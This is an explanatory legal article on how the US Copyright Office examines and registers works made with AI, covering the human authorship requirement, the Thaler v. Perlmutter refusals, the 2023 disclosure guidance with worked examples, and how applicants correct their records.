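# How the US Copyright Office registers works made with AI, and what the Supreme Court's 2026 denial in Thaler v. Perlmutter confirmed

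## What copyright registration does and who counts as an author

The US Copyright Office examines and registers claims to copyright. It refused to register a picture that Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, said his AI system had made alone. Two courts upheld the refusal, and on March 2, 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Thaler's claim was unusual because most of the Office's work with AI concerns pictures, books and songs that a person helped make. For these works, the Office asks what the AI system contributed and registers the rest, a practice based on law much older than generative AI. By January 2026 it had registered thousands of works that people created using AI, according to the Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a separate suit brought by an artist.

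### What registration adds to copyright

Under section 102(a) of the Copyright Act of 1976, copyright protects "original works of authorship fixed in any tangible medium of expression". Protection begins when the author fixes the work, for instance by writing a poem down or saving a drawing to disk, and it gives the author the exclusive right to copy and distribute the work, among other rights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Brief for Appellees* (2024) in Thaler's case points out that, under section 408(a), registration "is not a condition of copyright protection". The Office's decision to register or refuse a work therefore neither creates nor ends a copyright. It records the Office's view of the claim, and a court can disagree.

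Registration mostly gives the owner an advantage in litigation. The rules are in chapter 4 of the Act, whose text appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Notice, Deposit, and Registration*. Under section 411(a), the owner of a United States work generally cannot sue for infringement before registering it. An applicant whom the Office has refused can still sue without a certificate if the paperwork was in proper form, but must send notice and a copy of the complaint to the Register of Copyrights, the head of the Office. The Register then has sixty days to join the suit and argue about whether the claim was registrable.

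Under section 410(c), if the owner registered before first publication or within five years after it, a court must treat the certificate as prima facie evidence (evidence that stands unless the opponent rebuts it) that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are true. For later registrations, the judge decides how much weight the certificate deserves. According to the legislative note on GovInfo, the five-year limit exists because the facts are likely to be less reliable the longer an owner waits after publication. According to the copy of the note on Justia, the Office, unlike a patent examiner, does not examine a claim for basic validity before it issues a certificate.

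The Office is interested in what an AI system contributed largely because a registration certificate creates a presumption that the applicant's statements are true. The examiner has little besides those statements and a copy of the work, yet a defendant has to overcome the presumption. If an applicant claimed a whole illustrated book without disclosing that an AI system had determined the visible form of its pictures, a court would start by presuming that the applicant had authored them.

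Under section 412, an owner who wins an infringement suit cannot get attorney's fees or statutory damages if the infringement began before the effective date of registration. Statutory damages are sums that a court may award without proof of actual loss. An owner who registers a published work within three months of first publication keeps both remedies, even against someone who started copying before registration. The effective date is the day on which the Office has received an application, copy and fee that it or a court later finds acceptable. An applicant who gets a refusal overturned after two years therefore keeps the original date.

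### From the application to a court

The U.S. Copyright Office says it handles about half a million applications a year. Each consists of a form, a fee and a copy of the work, called the deposit. Section 409 requires the applicant to name the claimant and, unless the work is anonymous or pseudonymous, the author. The form also asks for the author's nationality or domicile, the year of completion, the date of any publication, and whether the work was "made for hire" (roughly, by an employee on the job, in which case the law treats the employer as the author). If the work builds on earlier material, the applicant must identify that material and state briefly what is new. A final clause, section 409(10), lets the Register ask for anything else that bears on the "existence, ownership, or duration of the copyright". The Office has relied on that clause in court to defend its questions about AI.

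A registration specialist, the Office's term for an examiner, then checks the claim against the deposit. Under the wording of section 410, the Register "shall" register a claim that meets the requirements and "shall" refuse one that does not, with written reasons. In practice, the examiner can first write to the applicant and offer to register a narrower claim. Lack of human authorship is one of fifteen grounds for refusal in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Administrative Appeals* (2021), a chapter of the Compendium, which is the Office's manual of registration practice. The Office's *Requests for Reconsideration*, a 2017 circular, already listed it among the most common grounds.

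An applicant who disagrees with a refusal has three months to file a first request for reconsideration, in writing and with a fee. A staff attorney who took no part in the original examination reviews the claim afresh, without a hearing. The Office has four months to answer, but the applicant does not win by default if it misses that deadline. After a second refusal, the applicant has another three months to ask the Review Board to reconsider, and this time must address the reasons for the latest refusal. Under the current regulation (eCFR, *Reconsideration Procedure for Refusals to Register*), the Board has three members: the Register and the Office's General Counsel, or their stand-ins, and a third person the Register chooses.

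The Board decides by two votes, after considering the case afresh on paper only. It may take account of general knowledge and what the Office already knows. This matters for AI works because the Board can draw on what it knows about how a particular image generator works and need not rely on the applicant's description. Its decisions are good evidence of how the Office reasons, but they set no precedent, so an applicant in a later case cannot hold the Board or the Office to them.

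The Board's decision is the agency's final action, and an applicant can challenge it in federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs challenges to federal agencies. An applicant who already knows of an infringer can sue the infringer instead. In a challenge to the refusal, the judge decides whether it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law", not whether she would have registered the work herself. An agency fails that test if it ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, did not consider the relevant factors, or made a clear error of judgment. The judge reviews only the record the agency had, so an applicant cannot make up for a thin application with new facts in court. The agency's findings of fact stand if a reasonable mind could accept the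 evidence for them as adequate, even if the judge would have found otherwise.

On questions of law, however, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* requires judges to use their own independent judgment about what a statute means. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts this but argues, as a litigant, that courts should still defer to it when it applies a settled legal standard to the facts of one application. Whether "author" covers only human beings is plainly a question of law, and Millett (2025) treated it as one in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Whether a person controlled an AI output closely enough to be its author is a mixed question of law and fact. The more a court treats that question as factual, the less likely it is to overturn the Office's refusals. The Congressional Research Service's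 *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* explains that the Office's view of the statute does not bind judges, though it may carry some weight as expertise.

### The tests of authorship

The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so the tests come from the courts. In the oldest of the leading cases, *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court described an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin; originator; maker", and held that a photograph can have one. As the Congressional Research Service summarises the decision, the photographer counted as an author because he had made creative choices about such things as composition, arrangement and lighting. The camera recorded the image, but the picture gave visible form to the photographer's ideas. Some applicants now argue that an AI system plays the same role as the camera. The Office rejects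 the comparison because, in its view, the user of an AI system decides too little of what ends up in the picture.

In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a dispute over a commissioned work, the Supreme Court gave the definition of an author that the Office quotes most readily. As a general rule, the author is "the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". Copyright covers expression, the particular form that someone gives an idea, but never the idea itself. If the idea is a lighthouse in a storm, the expression is the composition, the colours and the line of the cliff. So someone who supplied only the idea is not the author, however good the idea was and however long it took to find.

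Lower courts have applied this where one person gave instructions and another did the work, and the U.S. Copyright Office cited several of these decisions in its 2026 brief. In *S.O.S., Inc. v. Payday, Inc.* (1989), a woman described her company's needs to programmers but took no part in the coding, and the Ninth Circuit held that she was not an author of the program. In *M.G.B. Homes, Inc. v. Ameron Homes, Inc.* (1990), a home builder gave an outside contractor a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings. The Eleventh Circuit held that he was not their author either.

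*Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991) went the other way. Andrien had assembled a series of maps and hired a printing firm to combine them into one. The Third Circuit concluded that he could be the author even though the printer produced the final map, because he had directed the work in specific detail and the printer had not changed the substance of what he expressed. A person can therefore be the author of a work that someone else physically produces, provided the other person's part is only "rote or mechanical transcription". The Office chose these cases because they support its position, but *Andrien* also points to the argument an AI user would need to make, that the system only carried out what the user had already expressed.

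*Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co.* (1991) set the modern test of originality. The author must have created the work independently, and the work must have "at least some minimal degree of creativity". Most things that people write or draw meet this test. For works made partly with AI, the more important passage limits protection to "those components of a work that are original to the author", so copyright can cover one part of a work and leave another free for anyone to use. The Office applies this rule when it registers the text of a book but excludes its AI-generated pictures.

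### The human authorship requirement before generative AI

None of these decisions depended on whether an author must be human, because no machine or animal was a possible author in any of them. The Office faced that question in the 1960s, when it received an application to register a piece of music composed by a computer. Then, in fiscal year 1965, it received claims to an abstract drawing and to various compilations, all the "work" of computers. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report of the Examining Division, Copyright Office* (1965), the examiners explained why they could not refuse every work made with a computer. A typewriter is a machine too, and nobody thinks a manuscript loses its copyright because the writer typed it. For the examiners, the crucial question was whether a human was the author and had only used the computer as a tool, or whether the machine had both conceived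 the work and carried it out. They also recognized that applications might not reveal how a work was made, in which case the Office would register works it would have refused had it known the facts.

Abraham L. Kaminstein, the Register at the time, included the question in his own annual report for the same year but reworded it. He asked who had conceived and executed the "traditional elements of authorship", which he listed as literary, artistic or musical expression, or elements of selection and arrangement. Under this wording, an examiner can find that a person supplied some elements and a machine supplied others, which the examiners' all-or-nothing version did not really allow. The Office still starts from Kaminstein's sentence in its policy statement of March 16, 2023 on works containing AI-generated material (the 2023 guidance), as the passage on Digital Scholarship shows.

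In 1974, Congress created the National Commission on New Technology Uses of Copyrighted Works to study works that computers help to make. Its 1978 *Final Report* found no reasonable basis for thinking that a computer contributes any authorship. The report described the computer as "an inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter, and considered the person who used it the obvious author. This reasoning assumed that a computer does only what someone directs it to do, and the report stated that machines able to create works independently did not yet exist. The report is therefore solid support for the rule that a machine cannot be an author, but much weaker support for the idea that whoever switches the machine on must be one.

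According to a footnote in the report, examiners handling computer-made music by then asked for specific information about who had authored the piece, and they registered it only if the applicant had "exercised sufficient control over the production of the work". The Office takes broadly the same approach to AI now, nearly half a century later.

The human authorship rule entered the Compendium with the first edition, in 1973, which required works to "owe their origin to a human agent". In the second edition, in 1984, the Office changed "agent" to "being" and ruled out material that came solely from nature, plants or animals. Under the current third edition, from 2021, the Office refuses a claim if no human being created the work, and it will not register what a machine produces "randomly or automatically without any creative input or intervention from a human author". Read literally, that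 wording covers only machines that run with no human input, so it gives examiners little help when a person supplied some input and the machine did the rest.

The Ninth Circuit has ruled in two cases about works attributed to nonhumans. *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997) concerned a book that believers attributed to celestial beings. The court held that copyright law does not exist to protect the "creations of divine beings" and that some element of human creativity was necessary. It found that element in the way people had selected and arranged the revelations, so the book kept its copyright. *Naruto v. Slater* (2018) concerned photographs that a monkey had taken of itself. The court held that animals cannot sue under the Copyright Act, and noted that the Act's references to an author's widow and children imply a human being. That was a ruling on who may sue, so Millett, in her review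 of the precedents, wrote only that the Ninth Circuit had "strongly implied" a human authorship requirement.

She used the words "squarely held" only for the Seventh Circuit's decision in *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011). The court denied copyright to a wildflower garden because authors must be human and "works owing their form to the forces of nature" do not qualify. Of the three cases, this one is the closest to a dispute about AI because it involved a person with a creative plan. Kelley, an artist, had designed and planted the garden, but the court still held that its form came from nature. Someone who runs an AI system and keeps the output faces a similar difficulty, although an AI system, unlike a garden, takes instructions.

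## The Office's refusals of Thaler's image, 2018 to 2022

Kelley had planned and planted the garden, but Thaler told the Office when he applied to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" that a machine had created the picture autonomously. He kept to that through two requests for reconsideration. The Office's complete 37-page file on the application is in both the U.S. Copyright Office's *Notice of Filing Administrative Record* (2022) and Thaler's *Appellant's Appendix* (2024). The appendix also has the arguments that the two sides later made in court.

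### The application and the first two refusals

Ryan Abbott, Thaler's lawyer, filed the application on November 3, 2018. According to the form, the picture was made in 2012 and first published in the United States on May 25, 2016. The application came within five years of publication, so a registration would have carried the presumption of validity. Abbott named the "Creativity Machine", Thaler's name for his AI system, as the author. He described its contribution as "2-D artwork, Created autonomously by machine", marked the picture as a work made for hire and listed Thaler as the copyright claimant. To explain how the copyright had passed from the machine to Thaler, he wrote "Ownership of the machine". In a note to the Office, he asked it to register the picture "as a work-for-hire to the owner of the Creativity Machine".

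Abbott gave two reasons why Thaler should own the copyright, and they don't fit together well. If the picture was made for hire, the form should have listed Thaler as the author, and he needed no transfer of the copyright. If the machine was the author, he needed to acquire the copyright from it, and the only basis he offered was that he owned the machine. The examiner did not have to resolve this conflict, because both theories assume that there is a copyright to own.

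On August 12, 2019, the U.S. Copyright Office refused the claim because the picture "lacks the human authorship necessary to support a copyright claim". The only fact about the picture in the examiner's letter was Abbott's phrase from the form, "created autonomously by machine". The examiner cited *Burrow-Giles* and the *Trade-Mark Cases* (1879), in which the Supreme Court limited protection to the products of intellectual work that come from "the creative powers of the mind". The examiner added that a work's beauty, its commercial value and the effort behind it make no difference.

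Abbott asked for reconsideration that September. He agreed with the examiner that the submission "lacks traditional human authorship" but disputed the rule requiring it. Frank Muller, an attorney-advisor at the Office, answered on March 30, 2020, about five and a half months after the Office had stamped the request as received, though its own deadline is four months. Muller wrote that Thaler had not shown "sufficient creative input or intervention" by any human being.

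The Compendium passage Muller relied on, as the Review Board later quoted it, excludes what a machine produces "without any creative input or intervention". Muller's word "sufficient" would also exclude a work to which a person had contributed something, but too little. The difference did not affect Thaler, who claimed no contribution, but it matters a great deal to an artist who has spent a week adjusting prompts.

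Muller had also told Abbott, in effect, what kind of evidence was missing, but Abbott's second request, dated May 27, 2020, offered none. It repeated the first almost word for word, including the concession about human authorship. The Review Board did not decide the request until February 14, 2022. Shira Perlmutter, the Register, sat on the Board with Suzanne Wilson, the General Counsel, and Kimberley Isbell, a deputy director of policy.

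### Thaler's arguments and the Board's answers

The Board accepted Thaler's account that an AI system had created the picture "without any creative contribution from a human actor", because the Office generally takes the statements in an application as true. Thaler could then win only by producing evidence of human authorship or by persuading the Board to abandon what it called "a century of copyright jurisprudence".

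His main legal argument was that the Office had no authority for requiring a human author. The Copyright Act doesn't say that an author must be a natural person. The examiner's two Supreme Court cases came from what Abbott called the "Gilded Age", when cameras could not automate human creativity and courts had no reason to consider a machine that could. Abbott argued that the judges' comments about the mind were therefore dicta, passing remarks that do not bind later courts. He also argued that because the Supreme Court had read the Constitution's word "writings" flexibly in the old cases, the Office should read "authors" the same way.

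The Board replied that Congress had deliberately left "original works of authorship" undefined in 1976 to keep the courts' existing standard of originality, and that the courts had always treated authors as human. In *Burrow-Giles*, for instance, the Supreme Court had described copyright as a man's exclusive right to "the production of his own genius or intellect". The Board also cited two later Supreme Court decisions that repeat parts of *Burrow-Giles*, and the lower court cases about the celestial beings, the monkey and the wildflower garden. It cited the 1978 commission report, Kaminstein's question from 1965, and Compendium rules on subjects such as automated translations and X-ray images as well. It admitted that no section of the Compendium mentioned AI and that it knew of no American court that had considered whether an AI system could be an author. The closest ruling was a 2021 decision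 against Thaler himself, in which a federal court in Virginia held that an inventor under patent law must be a natural person.

Thaler was right that none of the copyright cases had settled the question, and the Board presented some of them as stronger than they were. It quoted the 1879 phrase as "the creative powers of the [human] mind", adding a bracketed word that the examiner did not include when quoting the same passage. It also cited *Naruto* as showing that a monkey cannot register a copyright, although the Ninth Circuit had ruled only on who may sue. But Thaler could not cite any contrary decision. The Office had required human authors since 1973, and keeping that rule was fairly defensible because the courts' language supported it, even though no court had yet applied that language to AI.

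Thaler also argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. The Constitution empowers Congress to grant copyrights in order to "promote the progress of science and useful arts". Abbott took this purpose to be economic, since exclusive rights make works more valuable and so lead people to produce more of them. He concluded that the Office had to allow protection for computer-generated works because it would serve that purpose. The Board answered that Congress does not have to protect everything the Constitution allows it to. In 1976 Congress had deliberately chosen narrower words than the Constitution's, which left other material for future Congresses to cover. The Board had to apply the statute, whether or not a different one would do more for progress.

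That seems enough to answer the argument, since Congress does not violate a grant of power by using only part of it. In a footnote, the Board also suggested that the Supreme Court had read the Constitution itself as requiring a human author. If so, Congress could not use the copyright clause to protect purely machine-made works. The Board didn't need this point and did not develop it.

Abbott argued mostly from policy. He conceded that an AI system does not respond to financial incentives, but argued that the people who build and own one do, and that copyright in the output would make their systems more valuable. Without copyright, he wrote, someone might have to use a person for work that a machine does better. He also thought naming the machine as author would be more honest, because people could then no longer take credit for its work. Finally, he cited a 1988 UK statute that protects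 computer-generated works and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for creating them as the author.

The Board regarded these as arguments about what the law should be, and it did not discuss the British statute. That statute gives Thaler limited support, because Parliament had to write a special rule to protect computer-generated works, which suggests that Congress would have to do the same. The British rule also treats a person as the author, while Thaler wanted the Office to name the machine.

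The Board did answer one policy objection. Abbott had warned that the requirement encourages people to lie, since anyone with a valuable AI-generated picture can register it by claiming to be its author. The Office knew about this one only because Thaler had been open about it. The Board was "unconvinced". It is a crime to knowingly misstate a material fact in an application, the Register can cancel an invalid registration, and applicants who mislead the Office "do so at their peril".

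Lying to the Office is dangerous for an applicant who gets caught, but Thaler pointed out in his June 2022 court complaint that the Office has no means of testing for AI-generated works. He argued that it would have registered the same picture if he had listed his company as the author. He was probably right, because an examiner has little evidence besides the form and the deposit.

The remaining argument was the one about works made for hire. Companies are not human, yet they can be authors under this doctrine. Abbott took this to mean that the Act already tolerates nonhuman authors, and he also saw it as a precedent for giving the copyright to the machine's owner, much as the law gives it to an employer. The Board had two answers:

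- A work is made for hire only if an employee prepared it or if the parties agreed in writing to treat a commissioned work that way. In both situations there is a binding contract, and the Creativity Machine cannot enter into one. Nor is it an "artificial person" like a company, which is made up of people who have legal personhood themselves.
- The doctrine settles who owns a work. It has no bearing on whether copyright protects the work in the first place.

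The point about ownership is the stronger of the two. Even if a machine could sign an employment contract, that would show only who should hold the copyright if there were one. Muller had already answered the comparison to companies in 2020, when he wrote that the Office's rule includes the human being who prepares a work on an organisation's behalf. If a newspaper is the legal author of an article, a reporter still wrote it. In the 2022 complaint, Thaler objected that the Office does not require a company registering a work made for hire to name the human who created it. That is true, but it shows only that the Office assumes there is a human author. Thaler still had no example of a protected work that no human had created.

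### What Thaler said about his own part

Since Thaler claimed no human contribution, the Board said in a footnote that it did not need to determine when human involvement in a machine-generated work would satisfy the statute. His lawyers later presented this as an advantage. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* recommended the case to the Supreme Court as "a clean vehicle" for deciding whether anyone can own a work generated using AI. But Thaler had given up the more ordinary claim to be the author himself, at the one stage where he could have put evidence for it on the record.

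The file contains one hint of a human role. In both requests, while explaining why Thaler should own the copyright, Abbott wrote that Thaler "was also the AI's user and programmer". He did not say what Thaler had done as its user. Neither the application nor the requests explain how the machine worked, whether anyone gave it instructions for this picture, or whether Thaler chose the picture from a larger batch. In a 2023 brief, the Office said it did not know which earlier works the machine had been trained on, so it could not tell whether the picture was original.

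Thaler's account changed in court. In January 2023 his lawyers told the district court that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI to create the Work" and that the system operated only at his direction. They also complained that the Office could have advised him to list himself as the author. The Office replied that none of this was in the file, and that directing a machine to make art is different from directing what the picture contains. The judge found that the new statements contradicted the record and came too late. In *Appellant's Opening Brief*, Thaler (2024) again described a work without "a direct contribution by a traditional human author", but he also called himself the system's "creator and user" and argued, as a fallback, that he was directly the author.

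Thaler made his plainest statement about his role in making the image after the Supreme Court declined to hear his case. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) reports that he told the firm's lawyers in conversation that he had neither prompted the system nor edited the image afterwards. This agrees with the 2018 application but is hard to reconcile with the 2023 motion, unless "instructions" meant only that he had built the machine and set it running. The motion is probably less reliable on this point, because his lawyers were arguing in it that the machine had acted as his employee, and that theory needs an employer who gives orders. Still, the 2026 remark is an unsworn recollection about a picture from 2012. Neither version affects the refusals, which rest on what he told the Office at the time.

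### The simplest rule in the Office's practice

Thaler's application was about the easiest AI application the Office could have received. Because he said that no human being had created any part of the work, the examiner did not have to separate the human parts from the rest or judge how closely someone had controlled the machine. The Office later used the application in its 2023 guidance as an example of a work with no human authorship. *The Copyright Office First Two AI Reports* (2025), an article in the *Journal of the Copyright Society*, quotes that passage.

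Few applicants are likely to disclaim all human contribution as Thaler did, since anyone who wants a certificate has good reason to mention whatever they contributed. In all of the Office's later rulings on AI works, the applicant claimed some part in the work. Jason Allen, for example, has gone to court over the Office's refusal to register an image that, according to Mayer Brown, took more than 600 prompts to refine. The Board's 2022 decision requires a human author, which Allen does not dispute, but leaves open whether writing those prompts makes him one.

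## What applicants must disclose, and what follows if they do not

Like Thaler, some other applicants listed an AI system as author or co-author. Others explained in a note that they had used one. Some disclosed nothing on the form but mentioned an AI tool in the work's title or acknowledgments. The U.S. Copyright Office (2023) described these applications in the 2023 guidance, its first instructions for registering works that contain AI-generated material.

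On June 28, 2023, Robert Kasunic and Erik Bertin, two officials in charge of registration policy, explained the guidance in a webinar, using invented works as examples. The transcript, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023), is still an applicant's best source of such examples. In February 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) told Congress that it would add AI examples to the Compendium, but in January 2026 its lawyers were still calling the 2021 edition current. In May 2026, in *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, Perlmutter (2026) promised more guidance on disclaimers later that year. That guidance is not among the announcements from late October to December 1 in the U.S. Copyright Office's *eCO Updates Effective January 5* (2026).

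### How much AI-generated material is enough

Under the guidance, applicants must disclose that a work includes AI-generated material and briefly explain what the human author contributed. They must also exclude from the claim any AI-generated material that is more than de minimis. Because the U.S. Copyright Office attached that threshold only to the exclusion, a cautious reader could think applicants had to report every use of AI, however small. At the webinar, Kasunic and Bertin said that applicants need not disclose de minimis material.

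They also told applicants to ask whether copyright would protect the AI-generated material if a person had made it. If so, the material is "appreciable", the Compendium's word for more than de minimis. Bertin showed the audience a picture of a car and a deer in a forest. If he had made the car and the deer and an AI system had generated the forest, he would have to disclose the forest, because copyright would protect a forest drawn by a person. If he had made the whole picture and used AI only to sharpen it, or to change the background from green to blue, he would not have to disclose anything.

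The test uses the low standard of originality from *Feist*, which normally helps applicants. Here it works against them, because a modest contribution from an AI system is enough to require a disclaimer. Faiyaz, an invented author in the Copyright Office's webinar, writes a children's book in rhyming couplets. He gets stuck six or seven times and has an AI system supply two lines each time. Bertin said he should disclaim those lines, even though he wrote everything else and drew all the illustrations.

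Most technical help falls below the threshold. A textbook publisher can use AI to check spelling and grammar, number the pages and produce a table of contents without telling the Office. Television producers can use it to blur faces and license plates without disclosing it. The same is true of a film editor who removes mud from a costume in one frame and has AI repeat the edit in the others. A record company can also use AI, without disclosing it, to isolate Elvis Presley's voice on an old recording and convert the sound from mono to stereo. But a director who uses AI to recreate the New York skyline for a remake must disclose that and disclaim the skyline, because the AI system added scenery that copyright would protect if a person had designed it. How advanced the software is and how much work it saves don't matter.

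Applicants also need not disclose AI-generated material they left out of the finished work. In another example, a novelist with writer's block asks an AI system for character names, plot points, chapter titles and some dialogue, then writes the book without using any of it. Kasunic added that names and short phrases are too slight for copyright, so an author can keep AI-generated ones in the book without a disclaimer. He said a general storyline is usually just an idea, but declined to say when a detailed plot becomes expression.

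Someone in the audience asked for a "very firm delineation" of how much counts as appreciable. Kasunic answered that the Office had no set number of words, pixels or musical notes. That's reasonable for a rule that has to cover songs, films and software, but an applicant with no legal training must then answer what Kasunic called a "mixed question of law and fact" before she can fill in the form.

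### An illustrated book, field by field

Another example is a simple mixed work, a chapter book called "Rainbow Valley" with text by Caitlyn and pictures generated by an AI system. She must use the Standard Application because the Office's other forms have no fields for excluding material. The table combines the instructions in the guidance with Bertin's answers at the webinar.

| Part of the application | What Caitlyn enters | Reason |
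|---|---|---|
| Author | Her own name | Using an AI system does not make it, or the company behind it, a co-author |
| Author Created | A tick beside "text" | She wrote the text and nothing else |
| Material Excluded | A tick beside "2D artwork", or "artwork generated by AI" in the "Other" space | This takes the pictures out of her claim |
| New Material Included | A tick beside "text" | This identifies what the registration will cover |
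| Note to Copyright Office | Nothing, or any further explanation she wants to give | The note is optional |
| Deposit | The whole book, pictures included | The Office wants a complete copy, even of parts she does not claim |

If the Office approves the claim, the registration covers the text but not the pictures. The electronic system returns an error message if Caitlyn completes only one of the two fields for excluded and new material. The "Other" spaces hold 1,800 characters, but the Office wants only a few words.

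Caitlyn can satisfy the Office without mentioning AI. Bertin said she could disclaim the pictures by ticking the artwork box or writing "all artwork in the deposit". Her certificate would then show that she did not claim the pictures, but not why. They might be AI-generated, old enough to be in the public domain (free of copyright), or owned by another illustrator. This is a little odd for a duty to disclose the use of AI, but the Office evidently cares more about the limits of the claim than the reason for them. Bertin described a disclaimer as "putting a flag on the registration", which courts and copyright owners can follow up in a dispute.

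Caitlyn might also have made creative choices about how the words and pictures fit together. If so, she could use the wording in the U.S. Copyright Office's guidance to claim the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of text created by the author and illustrations generated by artificial intelligence. The Office registered the text and arrangement of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* on this basis but excluded its AI-generated images.

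The form is less informative when the human and AI-generated material are of the same kind. Garrett, another invented author, writes a novel as an exchange of messages between a person and an AI system. He writes the person's messages and generates the others, then edits some of the generated ones. He can claim his own text and his "revisions and modifications to AI generated text", and he must disclaim the AI-generated text he did not change. But he doesn't have to identify which sentences he wrote and which were generated. If someone later copies two pages of the novel, a court will have to determine that. Kasunic accepted this at the U.S. Copyright Office webinar, saying that the Office leaves courts to decide whether a defendant took protected material.

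An applicant who is unsure what to write may simply state that the work contains AI-generated material. An examiner will then contact her and may tell her that she has nothing to disclaim.

An applicant can sometimes avoid the disclosure question by registering her own part before she adds anything from an AI system. Kasunic said this gives "the cleanest claim in copyright". If an author writes a book in Spanish and has an AI system translate it into English, she can register the Spanish text, and anyone who copies the translation infringes that text. Caitlyn could likewise register her manuscript before she adds the pictures. This works only if the human part exists separately first, so it would not help someone who retouches an AI-generated image.

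### Why the Office can require a disclaimer

The Copyright Act doesn't mention disclaimers for AI-generated material. The Office relies mainly on section 409(10), under which the Register can ask for anything bearing on a copyright's existence. A 1976 House committee report described this clause as a "catch-all" that would let the Register obtain "more specialized information". In its 2026 brief in Allen's case, the Office also cited section 409(9), which requires applicants registering compilations or derivative works (works based on earlier ones) to identify the earlier material and state briefly what they have added.

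The Office argues that it has not made a special rule for AI. Applicants already had to exclude four kinds of material: anything previously published, previously registered, in the public domain or owned by someone else. Kasunic called AI-generated material "a fifth category". An artist who makes a poster from the old illustrations in *The Wizard of Oz* excludes the old artwork and claims the new, using the same boxes as Caitlyn. The Office's lawyers traced the practice to forms in use as early as 1909, on which applicants had to identify the "New Matter in This Version".

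In *Ashton v. United States Copyright Office* (2018), a federal district court in Washington, D.C., upheld a refusal on similar grounds after an applicant would not give up a claim to text that copyright did not protect.

The legal basis for requiring disclosure looks sound. Whether an AI system determined a picture's form bears on whether copyright in the picture exists. Clause (10) would therefore apply even if a court decided that a newly generated picture is not "preexisting" material under clause (9).

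The comparison with older kinds of material is less convincing in practice because a false claim to an AI-generated picture is much harder to detect. An examiner or a defendant can find the original of a public-domain illustration, and an artist may complain if someone else claims their work, whereas an AI-generated picture often has no earlier original or other owner.

The *Wizard of Oz* artist also knows that she did not draw the old illustrations, whereas an artist who has refined an image through hundreds of prompts may sincerely believe that the result is her own work. To complete the form as the Office wants, the second artist has to concede the point she disputes. Allen would not, and the Office refused his application. *Copyrighting AI and Art* (IP & Media Law Updates, 2026) points out that it is not even clear what the Office would ask Ankit Sahni, who had software restyle his own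 photograph, to exclude.

### How many works the Office has registered

When Kasunic spoke in June 2023, the Office knew of fewer than 100 claims that included material from generative AI. The Office said that by February 2024 it had examined hundreds of such works and registered well over 100. It had refused others because the applicant did not follow the guidance or the work contained too little human authorship.

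The number of registrations had reached "hundreds" by January 2025, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025, "the 2025 report"). A year later it had reached "thousands." On April 21, 2026, Perlmutter put the number at more than 6,000, according to *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (Schliep, 2026). Three weeks later, she told a Senate subcommittee that the Office had registered more than 7,000 claims in which applicants had disclaimed AI-generated material.

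At roughly half a million applications a year, the Office must have received about 1.6 million between the guidance and Perlmutter's testimony. Dividing 7,000 by that number gives a little under half of one percent. But this is not the share of new works that contain AI-generated material, because the 7,000 includes only people who disclosed it and then got a registration. It leaves out:

- applicants who said nothing about their use of AI;
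- applicants who used AI only in ways too slight to disclose;
- applicants who registered their own part before adding AI-generated material;
- applicants whom the Office refused.

A single application can also cover many works, so the true share could be many times higher. Nobody can calculate it from these figures.

They don't give a success rate either, because the Office did not state how many applicants it had refused. Kasunic said in 2023 that disclosure "only occasionally results in refusal", but he was describing a very small number of claims, most of them simple. The steep rise since then shows that the Office regularly registers mixed works. The rise could reflect wider use of AI, better knowledge of the duty to disclose, or both.

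### Correcting the record

An applicant who forgot to disclose AI-generated material can still correct the omission. If the Office has not yet decided her claim, she contacts its Public Information Office, which adds a note for the examiner. The examiner may then write to ask what she contributed.

An applicant who already has a registration can apply for a supplementary registration, a separate record that corrects or adds to the first. The U.S. Copyright Office tells applicants to describe the human contribution under "Author Created", exclude the AI-generated material and identify the new material. If there is enough human authorship, the Office issues a new certificate with a disclaimer covering the AI-generated material.

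When an owner corrects her registration, the new certificate has its own effective date, but the old registration stays in the record with its original date. A court decides which date applies. If someone began copying the work between the two dates, the owner's right to statutory damages and attorney's fees may depend on the court's choice.

The Office has not been entirely consistent about applications from before March 16, 2023. In the guidance, it told earlier applicants to check their disclosures and correct them if necessary, and warned that they could lose the benefits of registration if they did not. Three months later, Kasunic said the Office was not requiring corrections. He called the decision whether to correct a "judgment call", which mattered mostly to owners who were about to sue. The Office was not generally reopening old registrations and would leave courts to assess them,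 though in its view they did not cover any AI-generated material.

Kasunic's position is fairer. The human authorship requirement was already in the Compendium, but the Office had not yet explained how to apply it to AI-generated material on the form.

### When an applicant says nothing

In the two best-known cases of undisclosed AI use, the Office learned about the AI because the applicants had attracted attention. The creator of *Zarya of the Dawn* announced on social media that the comic book's AI artwork had been registered, and Allen's image received national media coverage while his application was pending. The Office has also noticed the names of AI tools in titles and acknowledgments. As Thaler's lawyers pointed out in 2022, none of this would expose an applicant who keeps quiet about using AI.

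If the Office learns after registration that an applicant did not disclose AI-generated material, it can cancel the certificate when essential information "has been omitted entirely from the application or is questionable". If the work mixes human and AI-generated material, the Office may add a note to the record that clarifies the claim. These consequences can be mild. In *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Office cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one, which was probably about what the applicant would have received by disclosing the AI-generated images at the start.

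The risk is greater in an infringement suit, where the defendant has a reason to investigate how the owner made the work. Section 411(b) of the Copyright Act protects owners who made innocent mistakes in their applications. A court may disregard a registration only if the applicant knowingly gave the Office inaccurate information and the Register would have refused the claim had she known the truth.

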